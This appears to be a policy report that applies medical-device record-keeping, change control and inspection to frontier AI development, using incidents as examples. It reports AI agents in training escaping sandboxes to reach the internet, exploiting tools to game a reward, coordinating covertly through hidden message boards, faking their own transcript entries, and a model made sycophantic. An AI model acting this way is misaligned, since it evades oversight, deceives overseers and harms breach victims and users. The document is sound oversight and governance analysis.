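| Entry | Contents | Question an investigator could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Data versions | The source of each dataset, and which model wrote any synthetic text | Did a faulty model's output train a later one? |
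| Reward functions and graders | Every version, with samples of exactly what it received | Could a grader read the chain of thought? |
| Environments | Task versions, tools, credentials and network access | Which agents could reach the internet, and how? |
| Code commits | The exact version of the training and sandbox software | What changed between two runs? |
| Checkpoints | Saved weights, what each came from and where copies are running | Which models must a shutdown cover? |
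| Evaluation results | Scores, with the checkpoint, settings and test version | When did a behaviour first appear? |
| Approvals | Who let the run start, continue or restart, and on what evidence | Why did staff not stop it? |
| Known deviations | Broken tasks, outages and wrong settings, with the episodes affected | Where might training have rewarded the wrong behaviour? |

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach gives good examples of deviations. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to break into the package service to get online. Another agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but its interface did not allow this. It found that its browser had full control of the machine, used that to change the time, and earned a reward.

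OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. With a deviation log, staff who discovered a broken task could find every episode that used it and check what the model had learned to do, though the log would not make such tasks easier to prevent.

The lineage of data and checkpoints matters because a fault can pass from one model to another. OpenAI stopped training and using models derived from the prototype behind most of the breach, but it could do this only for the models it knew about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover whether the prototype had influenced OpenAI's commercial models, for example by writing training data for them. A complete record of data versions would let OpenAI look up the answer.

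### Size, retention and secrecy

Text takes up little space. Suppose a training run has 10 million episodes of 100,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). At about four bytes per token, the transcripts would take up 4 terabytes, as much as two checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each. A developer could keep every transcript from such a run and only some of the checkpoints.

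Reading the transcripts costs far more than storing them. METR's investigators used roughly $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models in six days to read about 1,300 transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long. The AI agents that did most of the reading made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. An index of settings, approvals and deviations would have shown the investigators where to look first.

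Tartal's *Documents, Change Control and Records* explains that the older US rule required manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of the device and for at least two years after its commercial release. If AI developers copied the rule literally, the two-year minimum would not cover research prototypes, which have no release date. A developer could instead keep the run record for as long as anyone uses the model or its descendants, and for some years afterwards. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to keep their model documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market.

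The developer could keep all transcripts of tests and training for a shorter period, then keep only the flagged ones and a random sample from each environment. Six months would be too short, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth cybersecurity incident. Customers' conversations need separate rules because they contain personal data.

Training methods are also trade secrets. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. Device makers have secrets too, but they show FDA the full record and may mark parts of it confidential, which helps the agency decide what to withhold if a member of the public requests the record.

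An AI developer could make the same arrangement with an outside reviewer. It could also publish a hash of each record, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. A reviewer who saw the record a year later could then confirm that nobody had edited it since the developer computed the hash, though the hash would not reveal earlier changes.

### How current practice compares

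AI developers already produce much of what a design history file contains, but they keep it in separate places and write it for different readers. A system card resembles the file's verification results, but readers usually cannot trace a result in the card to a particular dataset, grader or decision.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation results, give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, according to *Design of a Quality Management System*. An annex to the Act calls for the main design choices and the reasons for them, which are the core of a design history file. But this documentation describes the model as a whole, so a provider could probably comply without recording that one training environment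 had the wrong network settings for a week. The Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models on their own.

Internal experiment logs come closest to a device history record. Research teams commonly use software that automatically saves each run's settings, code version and scores, but it does not record why someone allowed a run to continue unless that person writes it down. In their joint guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to collect and analyse evidence when they respond to an incident. A device maker has much of its evidence before anything goes wrong, because it had to create the records as it worked.

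### What investigators could learn about the Hugging Face breach

Because OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning and actions from past training, it could investigate questions that nobody had asked at the time. Scores alone would have shown only that the agents were succeeding. OpenAI reviewed millions of episodes and found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often over part of a run that contributed to the prototype. It also found how improvised communication began. Agents left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test something, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone.

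METR's investigators had less detailed records. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those within its limits on time and computing. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR still could not be certain which agent first faked an entry in its own transcript. Recording the time of every action would have settled this and required almost no extra resources.

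The choice of transcripts affected the findings even more. OpenAI first selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simpler search, for every agent that had used the main message board, brought the total to about 1,300. METR then sampled 100 messages from the board, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, and identified the likely agent for six more. METR learned only from this larger set that agents had successfully faked some transcript entries.

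A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. A log of who or what stopped each run would show whether that is right.

METR's account also largely leaves out the earlier message board. METR reports that OpenAI said the move to a new package service on 6 July erased the board's messages, but OpenAI's report says it preserved the old service's storage the day before. Both can be true if the new service started empty and the old data was archived. But METR saw only one transcript from before the move.

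METR could not run the prototype either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was sensible containment, but it ruled out the kind of restart experiment that led Anthropic to revise its first explanation. A developer could keep one copy in an isolated environment for such experiments.

### Why a trace does not prove a cause

An engineer who traces a device's fault to a part or a line of code can replace that part or line and see whether the fault disappears. Tracing a model's behaviour leads only to the training conditions that preceded it, which may or may not have caused the behaviour.

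OpenAI words its explanation cautiously. It says that rewards for improvised communication in training "likely" made the message board a more obvious idea, and it "believes" the habit grew out of training with the official collaboration tool. The rising rate of probing fits that kind of explanation, but the model may also have probed more because it was becoming more capable and better at finding weaknesses.

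Checkpoints allow a stronger test. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour became common and repeats the next stretch of training twice, once with the suspect tasks and once without. If it saved 100 checkpoints at equal intervals, each stretch takes about 1% of the original run's compute. Running each version three times would take about 6%, and a large, consistent difference between the two versions would be good evidence that the tasks caused the behaviour.

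However, three repeats would miss a small effect, and a habit that built up over the whole run might barely change in one stretch. The test also depends on the rest of the run record, because the developer would need the original data, graders and environments. It might recreate dangerous behaviour, so it needs better containment than the original run had.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

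A separate line of research tries to trace a model's behaviour to individual training examples. This means determining how the model would have behaved without a given example. The direct method is to remove the example and retrain the model, but doing so for each of billions of examples is infeasible.

Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how much a training example affects a behaviour. The estimated effect of counting an example slightly more in training is −b·H⁻¹e. The vector e is the direction in which changing the weights most quickly increases the model's error on that example, b is the direction that most quickly strengthens the behaviour, and H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. For a large model, H is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights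 in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

In 2025, Liu, Blanton and colleagues made tracing faster with *OLMoTrace*, a tool that takes a model's answer and finds word-for-word matches in trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. It works because the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. A match doesn't establish that the document caused the answer, a serious limit that the researchers warn users about.

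In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues come closer to what a safety investigator needs. They identified patterns of internal activity that accompany traits such as flattery, and measured how far each training example would push a model towards those traits. These measurements predicted, before training, which datasets would bring out a trait, and caught examples that a language-model filter had missed. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights.

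*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, shows a limit of inspecting training data. They gave one model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model's preference for owls rose from 12% to about 60%. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different base models. An investigator could read every example in such a dataset and find nothing wrong, so a record of which model wrote the data would be much more useful.

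These methods mostly deal with fixed collections of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, and each episode depends on what it learned from earlier ones, so removing one would change those that follow. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach appears to have come largely from reinforcement learning. For now, tracing can suggest which data or tasks to leave out when a developer repeats training from a checkpoint, but the developer still has to repeat the training.

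### Candid records and litigation

Internal records carry the same legal risk as candid incident reports, and device makers have only limited protection from it. Patients who sue in the US can demand complaint files, CAPA records and internal emails. Part 803 provides that a report is not necessarily an admission, and federal evidence rules stop patients from using a later fix to prove that the original product was defective. Marking a record as confidential helps against public-records requests but does not block a court order.

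Until 2026, device makers could withhold reports of internal audits and management reviews from FDA inspectors, though an executive had to certify in writing, if asked, that the company had carried out the audits and reviews and taken any corrective action they required. When FDA proposed to end the exemption, several commenters warned that the reports might become less complete or less useful. FDA replied that other regulators could already read them, and that its own inspectors had always had access to the underlying complaints and corrective actions.

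Device makers keep these records despite the risk because the law requires them to, and a missing complaint file is itself a violation. The requirement does not guarantee candour. St. Jude, for example, repeatedly concluded that a cause "could not be determined". But a manufacturer cannot lawfully reduce its exposure by keeping no file, which an AI developer with no comparable duty can often do.

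Companies can also run an investigation through their lawyers. OpenAI's outside counsel worked on the response to the breach, assisted by experts retained from the security firm CrowdStrike. US courts often protect material that lawyers commission to prepare for litigation, though in 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. Outside investigators face a related pressure. METR says it knew its report could discourage companies from inviting researchers in after an incident, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

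The safe harbours proposed for AI mostly protect things other than internal investigation files. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish a model card and design specifications. The bill would reward public documentation but would not protect an internal investigation file. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, an exemption similar to FDA's confidentiality rule.

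US hospitals have a legal protection closer to what AI developers would need. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a certified safety organisation, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain that analysis, though they can still obtain the patient's original records. An AI law could similarly protect investigators' written opinions about causes while keeping transcripts, alerts, approvals and test results available to the courts.

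Plaintiffs would lose some of the clearest statements of a company's conclusions. But they would keep the kind of evidence that exposed the device makers, such as the laboratory reports at Philips and the battery supplier's findings at St. Jude. The law could also protect only developers that keep a complete original record, so a developer that deleted its transcripts would lose the protection.

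## Change control for models, prompts and safeguards

A device manufacturer's records describe the approved version of a product, and change control keeps the product and its records consistent as staff make changes. Frontier AI developers make changes far more often than device makers do, and they change more things, including model weights, system prompts, filters and the servers that run them.

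### How a device maker handles a change

Suppose nurses complain that the infusion pump's alarm is too quiet, and an engineer proposes raising the volume in software. The engineer describes the change and the reason for it, and the team works out how it affects risk. A louder alarm uses more power, and a pump running on its battery might stop sooner, so the team has to retest battery life as well as volume. Someone with authority approves the results, the firm releases the software, and the record shows which pumps have it.

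The risk assessment is easy to skimp on, because small changes can have effects far from the edited code. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives the example of an operating system upgrade that unintentionally affects a device's drivers. FDA treats every bug fix, patch and "tweak" as a design change, whatever the manufacturer calls it. By that standard, a one-line edit to a model's system prompt is a design change.

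### When a software change needs a new submission

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use, and it cannot sell the changed device until FDA clears it. For other changes, FDA relies on the manufacturer's quality management system and can inspect the records.

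The test covers improvements as well as new dangers. If a manufacturer changes its software to reduce a known risk or in response to injuries, it will probably need a new 510(k). According to RAPS's report on the draft guidance, FDA typically considers a pure security update minor, and a change that only restores the last cleared specification most likely needs no submission. The draft's flowchart also included a question about whether a change creates or requires a new control for a hazard that could cause significant harm, according to MPO's *Regulatory Perspectives*.

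An AI developer has no equivalent agency to apply to, but it could use the same test internally. A team could approve its own minor changes and send any change that could significantly affect safety to reviewers outside the team.

### Predetermined change control plans

The 510(k) rules suit a device that changes rarely. The maker of an AI device may want to retrain its model whenever it has enough new data, and a new submission each time would be slow. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, FDA reviews them together, and later changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

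The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. The December 2024 version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), spells them out:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, the reason for each, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether software or people will carry them out.
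- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update, tell users and monitor the results.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, how one change affects another, and the effect of making them all.

If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may retest only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. If the manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally considered adulterated under the law. Rewriting the plan usually requires a new submission, so the manufacturer cannot simply loosen a pass mark after a change fails to meet it.

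In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many emergencies. After retraining, the model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can offer that use, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Frontier models also gain abilities that nobody planned, and a plan for them would likewise need to exclude new uses that it has no method for testing.

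One example is Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans. FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update, which adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the scan. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. On the same 300 patients, the share of cases detected rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.2 to +9.1 points. The new version therefore passed, although the data do not show that it is better.

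The margin was generous. A new version could have stayed within it while detecting just over 31% of cases, about a quarter fewer than the first version. The company also reused the patients from the original study. FDA asks manufacturers how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly, and AI developers who run the same benchmarks on every model have that problem on a much larger scale.

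These plans cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems but does not specify how much detail a provider must give, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### A draft plan for a frontier model

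A frontier developer could write such a plan for itself, with its safety reviewers taking FDA's role. The numbers below are illustrative, and in a real plan they would come from a risk analysis.

| Route | Change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | Reword the system prompt without adding tools or permissions | Flattery, deception and overreach each less than 1 percentage point above the reference version; release to 1% of users for a day, then 10%, then everyone |
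| Approved in advance | Retune a misuse filter | Misses at most 1% of a hidden set of dangerous requests and blocks at most 0.1% of harmless ones |
| Approved in advance | Change servers, routing or compilers | No wrong setting in 3,000 sampled live requests; test scores within half a point of the reference |
| Approved in advance | Train further with the same data sources and rewards | No capability threshold crossed; fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get round a block |
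| Full review | New base model, reward, tool or permission; weaker safeguard; unexpected capability; any change to the plan | Tests chosen for this change, a reviewer from outside the team and a named approver |
| Emergency | Return to an approved version, switch off a tool, tighten a filter or add a temporary instruction | Two people approve and record it at once; full review within two working days; expires after seven days without approval |

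Checking the first limit takes thousands of test conversations. Suppose both versions flatter the user in 5% of them, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the new version is less than one percentage point worse. This requires about 6.2 × 2p(1 − p)/d² independent conversations with each version, where p is the rate (0.05), d is the margin (0.01), and 6.2 comes from the chosen confidence and chance of success. That is about 5,900 each, which software can run in hours. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of conversations needed.

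The reference version has to stay fixed, because if each update only had to be within one point of the previous one, ten updates could add almost ten points of flattery without any of them failing. For this reason, FDA asks manufacturers to compare a changed device with both the original and the latest version.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides whether to approve a retrained medical AI model, approve it with conditions, send it to clinicians or reject it. In a trial on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the first model detected 72.3% of cases and a later one detected 70.2%. The later model was above the fixed minimum of 65%, but the software sent it for review because its detection rate was more than 1.5 percentage points below the first model's. The thresholds were illustrative and the researchers engineered many of the test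 conditions, so the trial shows that the rules work as written but little about how they would perform in a hospital.

The software raises a separate alarm when the model in use appears to be failing. A developer deciding whether to hold back an update needs to know about such a failure, because delay is more dangerous if the current version is causing harm.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main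 reward that limited flattery.

The company's own tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Willison (2025), a programmer who quotes OpenAI's account, considers it the biggest mistake that the company let the numbers overrule them. The testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, but none to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

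The live comparison was also a poor check on this change. Training had rewarded the model for winning users' approval, and the comparison measured the same thing, so a model that had learned to flatter would likely do well.

OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce GPT‑4o's sycophancy, and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its training and system prompts, expand its evaluations and let more users test models before release. According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, it also said it would block launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when the metrics looked good, and add an optional "alpha" phase for early feedback.

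Under the draft plan, this update would have gone to full review because it contained a new reward. A reviewer who knew what the reward was for might well have asked for a test of flattery, and an impact assessment would have had to consider the changes in combination, though neither is certain. OpenAI's new rule about blocking launches is a better safeguard in this case, because testers had noticed something wrong that they had no test for. The rule would be stronger if anyone who overruled an expert tester had to record the reason.

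### Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, bypassing its review process, to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The change was never tested, so no test could have caught it. xAI reversed the change, began publishing Grok's system prompts, added checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

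In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had made Grok follow outdated instructions for 16 hours. The instructions were to not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, even if that post was extremist. xAI took the bot offline on X, tested different instructions to find the lines responsible, and removed the old code. It could have run the same tests before the update if it had known that those lines would reach the model.

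In May, xAI already had a rule that prompt changes needed review, but somebody bypassed it. A developer can enforce such a rule by having its servers refuse any prompt that lacks an approver's digital signature. That would not necessarily have prevented the July failure, in which the faulty text came from elsewhere in the software. To catch such text, the developer would have to compare the complete text that reaches the model, after every component has added its part, with the approved version.

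The two incidents had different immediate causes, but in both, Grok received instructions that nobody had properly approved. If xAI had defined the May problem that way, its staff would have had a reason to look for other ways unapproved instructions could enter the prompt, and the July incident would have counted as a recurrence. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice deliberate edits, but only if the published text is what the model receives.

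### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's models give worse answers, although nobody had changed the weights. InfoQ (2025) gives the dates and models.

| Fault | What it affected | How Anthropic reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August | Corrected the routing, starting on 4 September |
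| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Rolled back the configuration |
| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks | Rolled back the code and changed the calculation |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work between servers, and the share peaked at twenty times that level. An engineer who assessed this change alone might have found nothing wrong with it. Device makers have to consider how a change interacts with the rest of the product, but they can do this only for faults they know about.

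Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, and partly because scores varied too much for a small decline to stand out. Users noticed, but symptoms differed between platforms and their reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records that the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September, and closed the incident on 17 September. The company then adopted more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the live service.

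Checking the routing itself would have been much quicker than testing answer quality. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, looking up which servers had handled 375 random Sonnet 4 requests would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The draft plan's sample of 3,000 would almost certainly have found several. The routing check would not have caught the compiler fault, because the requests it affected went to the right servers.

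Device regulators also have difficulty detecting gradual declines in accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues point out that FDA's adverse event database cannot capture them because they are not reportable events. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers' associations nevertheless told FDA that existing QMS duties were enough to monitor AI devices. Those duties include complaint handling and monitoring, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer also needs automated checks designed to find small declines.

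### Release and rollback in 2026

Developers commonly release a change to a small share of users first and keep the previous version ready. They can reverse a prompt or a routing rule within minutes. Restoring older weights takes longer because developers have to load them across their servers, and OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. Customers who build on a model can often choose a fixed, dated version, but app users usually get whatever the developer has released.

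Small changes can still cause problems. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic investigated faulty changes to Claude Code, its coding product, and reverted one of them on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company then ran its automated code reviewer on those changes. When given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found a bug in how the product stored earlier context, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is giving the reviewer access to more code as a result.

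Testing a review tool on past faults is a sensible effectiveness check, though one bug is a very small sample. Anthropic would also need to know how often the tool flags harmless changes, because engineers soon ignore a tool that is usually wrong.

People may also dispute the reason for a change. Anthropic said it had trimmed the context of idle sessions to make the product respond faster, but a commenter on Hacker News suspected it wanted to cut costs. FDA asks manufacturers to give a specific rationale for each planned change. A rationale written before release would help reviewers judge whether the benefit justified the risk and, later, whether the change had achieved its purpose.

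Rollback cannot recall an email that an agent has sent or undo what another model has learned from the faulty version's output. It can also bring back a fault that the newer version had fixed, so the draft plan allows an emergency return only to a version that is still approved. If a developer has since found a serious flaw in the older version, it should withdraw the approval and have another fallback, such as switching off the affected tools.

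### Restarting after an incident

When a developer resumes work after an incident, it is putting a changed system into use, so the restart needs its own assessment, tests and approval. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026 on weak evidence. It had brought a rebuilt package service online early on 6 July, and that afternoon three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July.

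Those three consecutive failures did not prove containment. Even if the attempts were independent, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 63%. The first confirmed success came less than 47 hours after the rebuild. Agents had also exchanged messages through a second instance of the service in June, so whoever approved the restart needed evidence about every shared service, including those that had not failed.

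In its August 2026 plan, OpenAI says it will clarify who has authority over certain decisions, including "approving restoration". The plan does not name an approver or specify what evidence they need. The approver should not be responsible for finishing the evaluation on time. OpenAI's incident responders could recommend a restart, for example, and a senior member of its security or safety staff could approve it.

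NIST, NSA and CISA, whose joint guidance calls for verified containment before agents resume work, also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. AI attackers should be used only where they could not harm critical systems if they went too far. Applied to OpenAI's restart, this advice suggests four pieces of evidence:

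- a complete list of the services that agents can reach or share;
- the results of deliberate attacks on each of them, including by methods that agents had not yet used;
- a planted escape attempt that the monitors detected;
- a timed drill in which staff stopped every agent.

The developer could then restart with a few agents and stop if any of them made an outside connection. In July, three days passed between the first connection and the first theft of data from Hugging Face, so a closely watched two-day trial might have prevented the breach. But a small trial could have missed the flaw, since fewer agents have fewer chances to find one. The developer would therefore need to add agents gradually and keep the same stopping rule.

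### Whether slower changes would delay safety fixes

FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. Fibresolve's maker published the results of its first update about two years after authorisation. Frontier developers sometimes release several models in a few weeks and edit prompts and filters between releases. If each change took 90 days to review, a developer could not respond to a new attack before attackers had switched to other methods.

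Delay can harm patients too. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that without well-designed change plans, regulation could hold up improvements to AI tools for surgeons. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that it is still unclear whether these plans deliver the efficiencies manufacturers wanted.

Copying the 510(k) test literally would have been harmful in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI made an emergency edit to the prompt to improve safety in response to harm, and a change of that kind probably needs a new submission. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, who would have been left with the sycophantic version until a regulator had reviewed the edit. The rollback would have been easier to justify because it restored an earlier version.

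The draft plan avoids this by letting staff make protective changes first and review them afterwards. OpenAI's update, the alterations to Grok and the change to Anthropic's routing could all have waited, because they were not urgent safety fixes and holding them for a few days of tests would have left no one exposed to a known danger. Waiting would have put the companies at a disadvantage against rivals that do not wait, but that is a commercial objection, not a safety one.

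The safety objection is stronger for new models, which can be safer than the ones they replace. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra tried to get past barriers less than a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so delaying its release by a month would have kept customers on the model that did this more. But GPT-6 Astra also carried out more unsanctioned attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. A reviewer has to compare the new model with the one people would otherwise use for each kind of harm separately, and could release it first for the uses where it is clearly safer.

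Slow approval also encourages teams to save up changes and release them together. That makes faults harder to trace, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that changes that look harmless alone can do damage together. A developer can reduce this pressure by automatically approving small changes that pass their tests and reserving human review for the rest. Running the 5,900 conversations needed to test a prompt for flattery would take far less time than a review board meeting.

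The emergency route is the easiest part of such a plan to abuse, because a team with a deadline can describe almost any change as urgent. The draft allows only protective changes by that route and makes them expire after a week. A developer should also count the emergency changes. If a team made 40 changes in a quarter and called 15 of them emergencies, managers would need to find out whether its product is failing unusually often or the team is avoiding review.

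## Who checks the quality system, and with what power

Managers may prefer not to look closely at their own team's emergency changes if no one else counts them. Device makers face several further checks, from the firm's own auditors to FDA, which can ask a court to stop production. AI developers have built versions of the internal checks, but no US agency routinely inspects the developers the way FDA inspects device makers.

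### Managers, auditors and certification bodies

ISO 13485 makes senior managers responsible for the QMS. They must set its objectives, pay for it, and appoint a manager to report on how well it works. Internal auditors test it. At the infusion pump's manufacturer, an auditor might take 20 closed complaints about quiet alarms and check that each file gives a reason for not reporting the problem to FDA. The auditor works for the manufacturer, and so reports any problems to the people who would be embarrassed by them.

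A certification body is an outside company that a manufacturer pays to audit its QMS against ISO 13485. It can withhold or withdraw its certificate, which may shut the manufacturer out of some markets, but it cannot order a recall. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the breast implant maker PIP was using unapproved industrial silicone, although the German certification body TÜV Rheinland had audited its quality system for years. The auditors announced their visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. EU rules now require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

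Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in several countries accept a single audit of a manufacturer by a private organization. FDA then skips routine inspections of that site, though it can still inspect in response to a specific concern. According to FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), auditors must tell the participating regulators about any public health threat or fraud within five working days of the audit's end. An ordinary ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection, and FDA does not issue such certificates.

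### What an FDA investigator examines

The agency's inspection manual, Compliance Program 7382.850, took effect with the new device rule on 2 February 2026. It groups the requirements into six areas: management oversight, design, change control, purchasing, production, and measurement and improvement. On a first visit, investigators work through a fixed list that includes complaint handling, corrective action, internal audits and management review. On most later visits, they examine at least one topic in each area and check compliance with separate rules, such as those on event reporting.

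Investigators choose what to examine based on risk. Before visiting the pump manufacturer, an investigator would read its adverse event reports and recall history. If these pointed to silent alarms, the investigator could follow one complaint through the CAPA file to the software change and its validation. FDA prioritizes high-risk devices, such as implants and life-support equipment, and devices with many recalls. It can also send investigators in response to a complaint, a suspicion of fraud or a warning from another regulator. If a manufacturer delays or refuses an inspection, the law treats its devices as adulterated.

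Investigators may now read internal audits, management reviews and supplier audits, but they do not read them on every visit. In May 2026 Keisha Thomas, an FDA official, said that investigators need a reason to do so, such as violations in risk management. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency had by then done just over 100 inspections under the new rule, and that problems with risk management were the most common finding.

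A lawyer at Johnson & Johnson said at the same meeting that the company was being "more careful" about the language of its audits. That could make the audits more accurate or less candid, and it is too early to tell which after three months of inspections. But the new access lets an investigator compare what managers were told with the underlying files. The same kind of comparison exposed the omitted death at St. Jude.

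### From an observation to a court order

After an inspection, FDA decides whether it needs to act. The agency does not have to follow the stages below in order and can go straight to court over a serious hazard.

| Stage | What FDA does | Effect on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The investigator lists violations on a document called Form 483 | It should reply within 15 business days with a plan and evidence |
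| Classification | FDA marks the inspection "no action", "voluntary action" or "official action" indicated | "Official action" usually leads to a warning letter or more |
| Warning letter | FDA sets out significant violations and asks for prompt correction | The next inspection checks whether the fixes worked |
| Administrative action | FDA detains devices, orders a recall or, in limited cases, imposes a fine | It loses control of the timing |
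| Seizure | A court takes possession of the devices | It cannot sell them |
| Injunction | A court forbids production or sale until the manufacturer meets set conditions | Breaking the order is contempt of court |
| Prosecution | The government brings criminal charges | Individuals as well as the company may face conviction |

A consent decree is an injunction whose terms the manufacturer has accepted. One stopped most production at Philips's Pennsylvania plants in 2024.

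One of the manual's examples of a violation that warrants official action closely fits the three recalls. In it, a firm underestimates a risk, or relies on outdated information about it, and so decides against a formal investigation or corrective action. An investigator can cite that decision even if the paperwork is complete.

The manual also covers firms that fix their violations after a warning letter, pass the next inspection and then violate the rules again. FDA attributes this to a failure to maintain the QMS. The agency can ask such a firm to have an outside expert audit it yearly for up to two years. The chief executive must certify that they have personally read the expert's report and that the firm has made every correction it calls for. A false certification can make the case a criminal one.

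Regulators often use these powers late. FDA sent Medtronic its warning letter about two years after the pump recall began, and the Philips decree came almost three years after that company's recall.

### Whether inspections work

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether a bad inspection is followed by more recalls. It matched 4,767 FDA inspections over seven years with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants. Recalls are a better measure here than violations because a lenient inspector can leave violations unrecorded.

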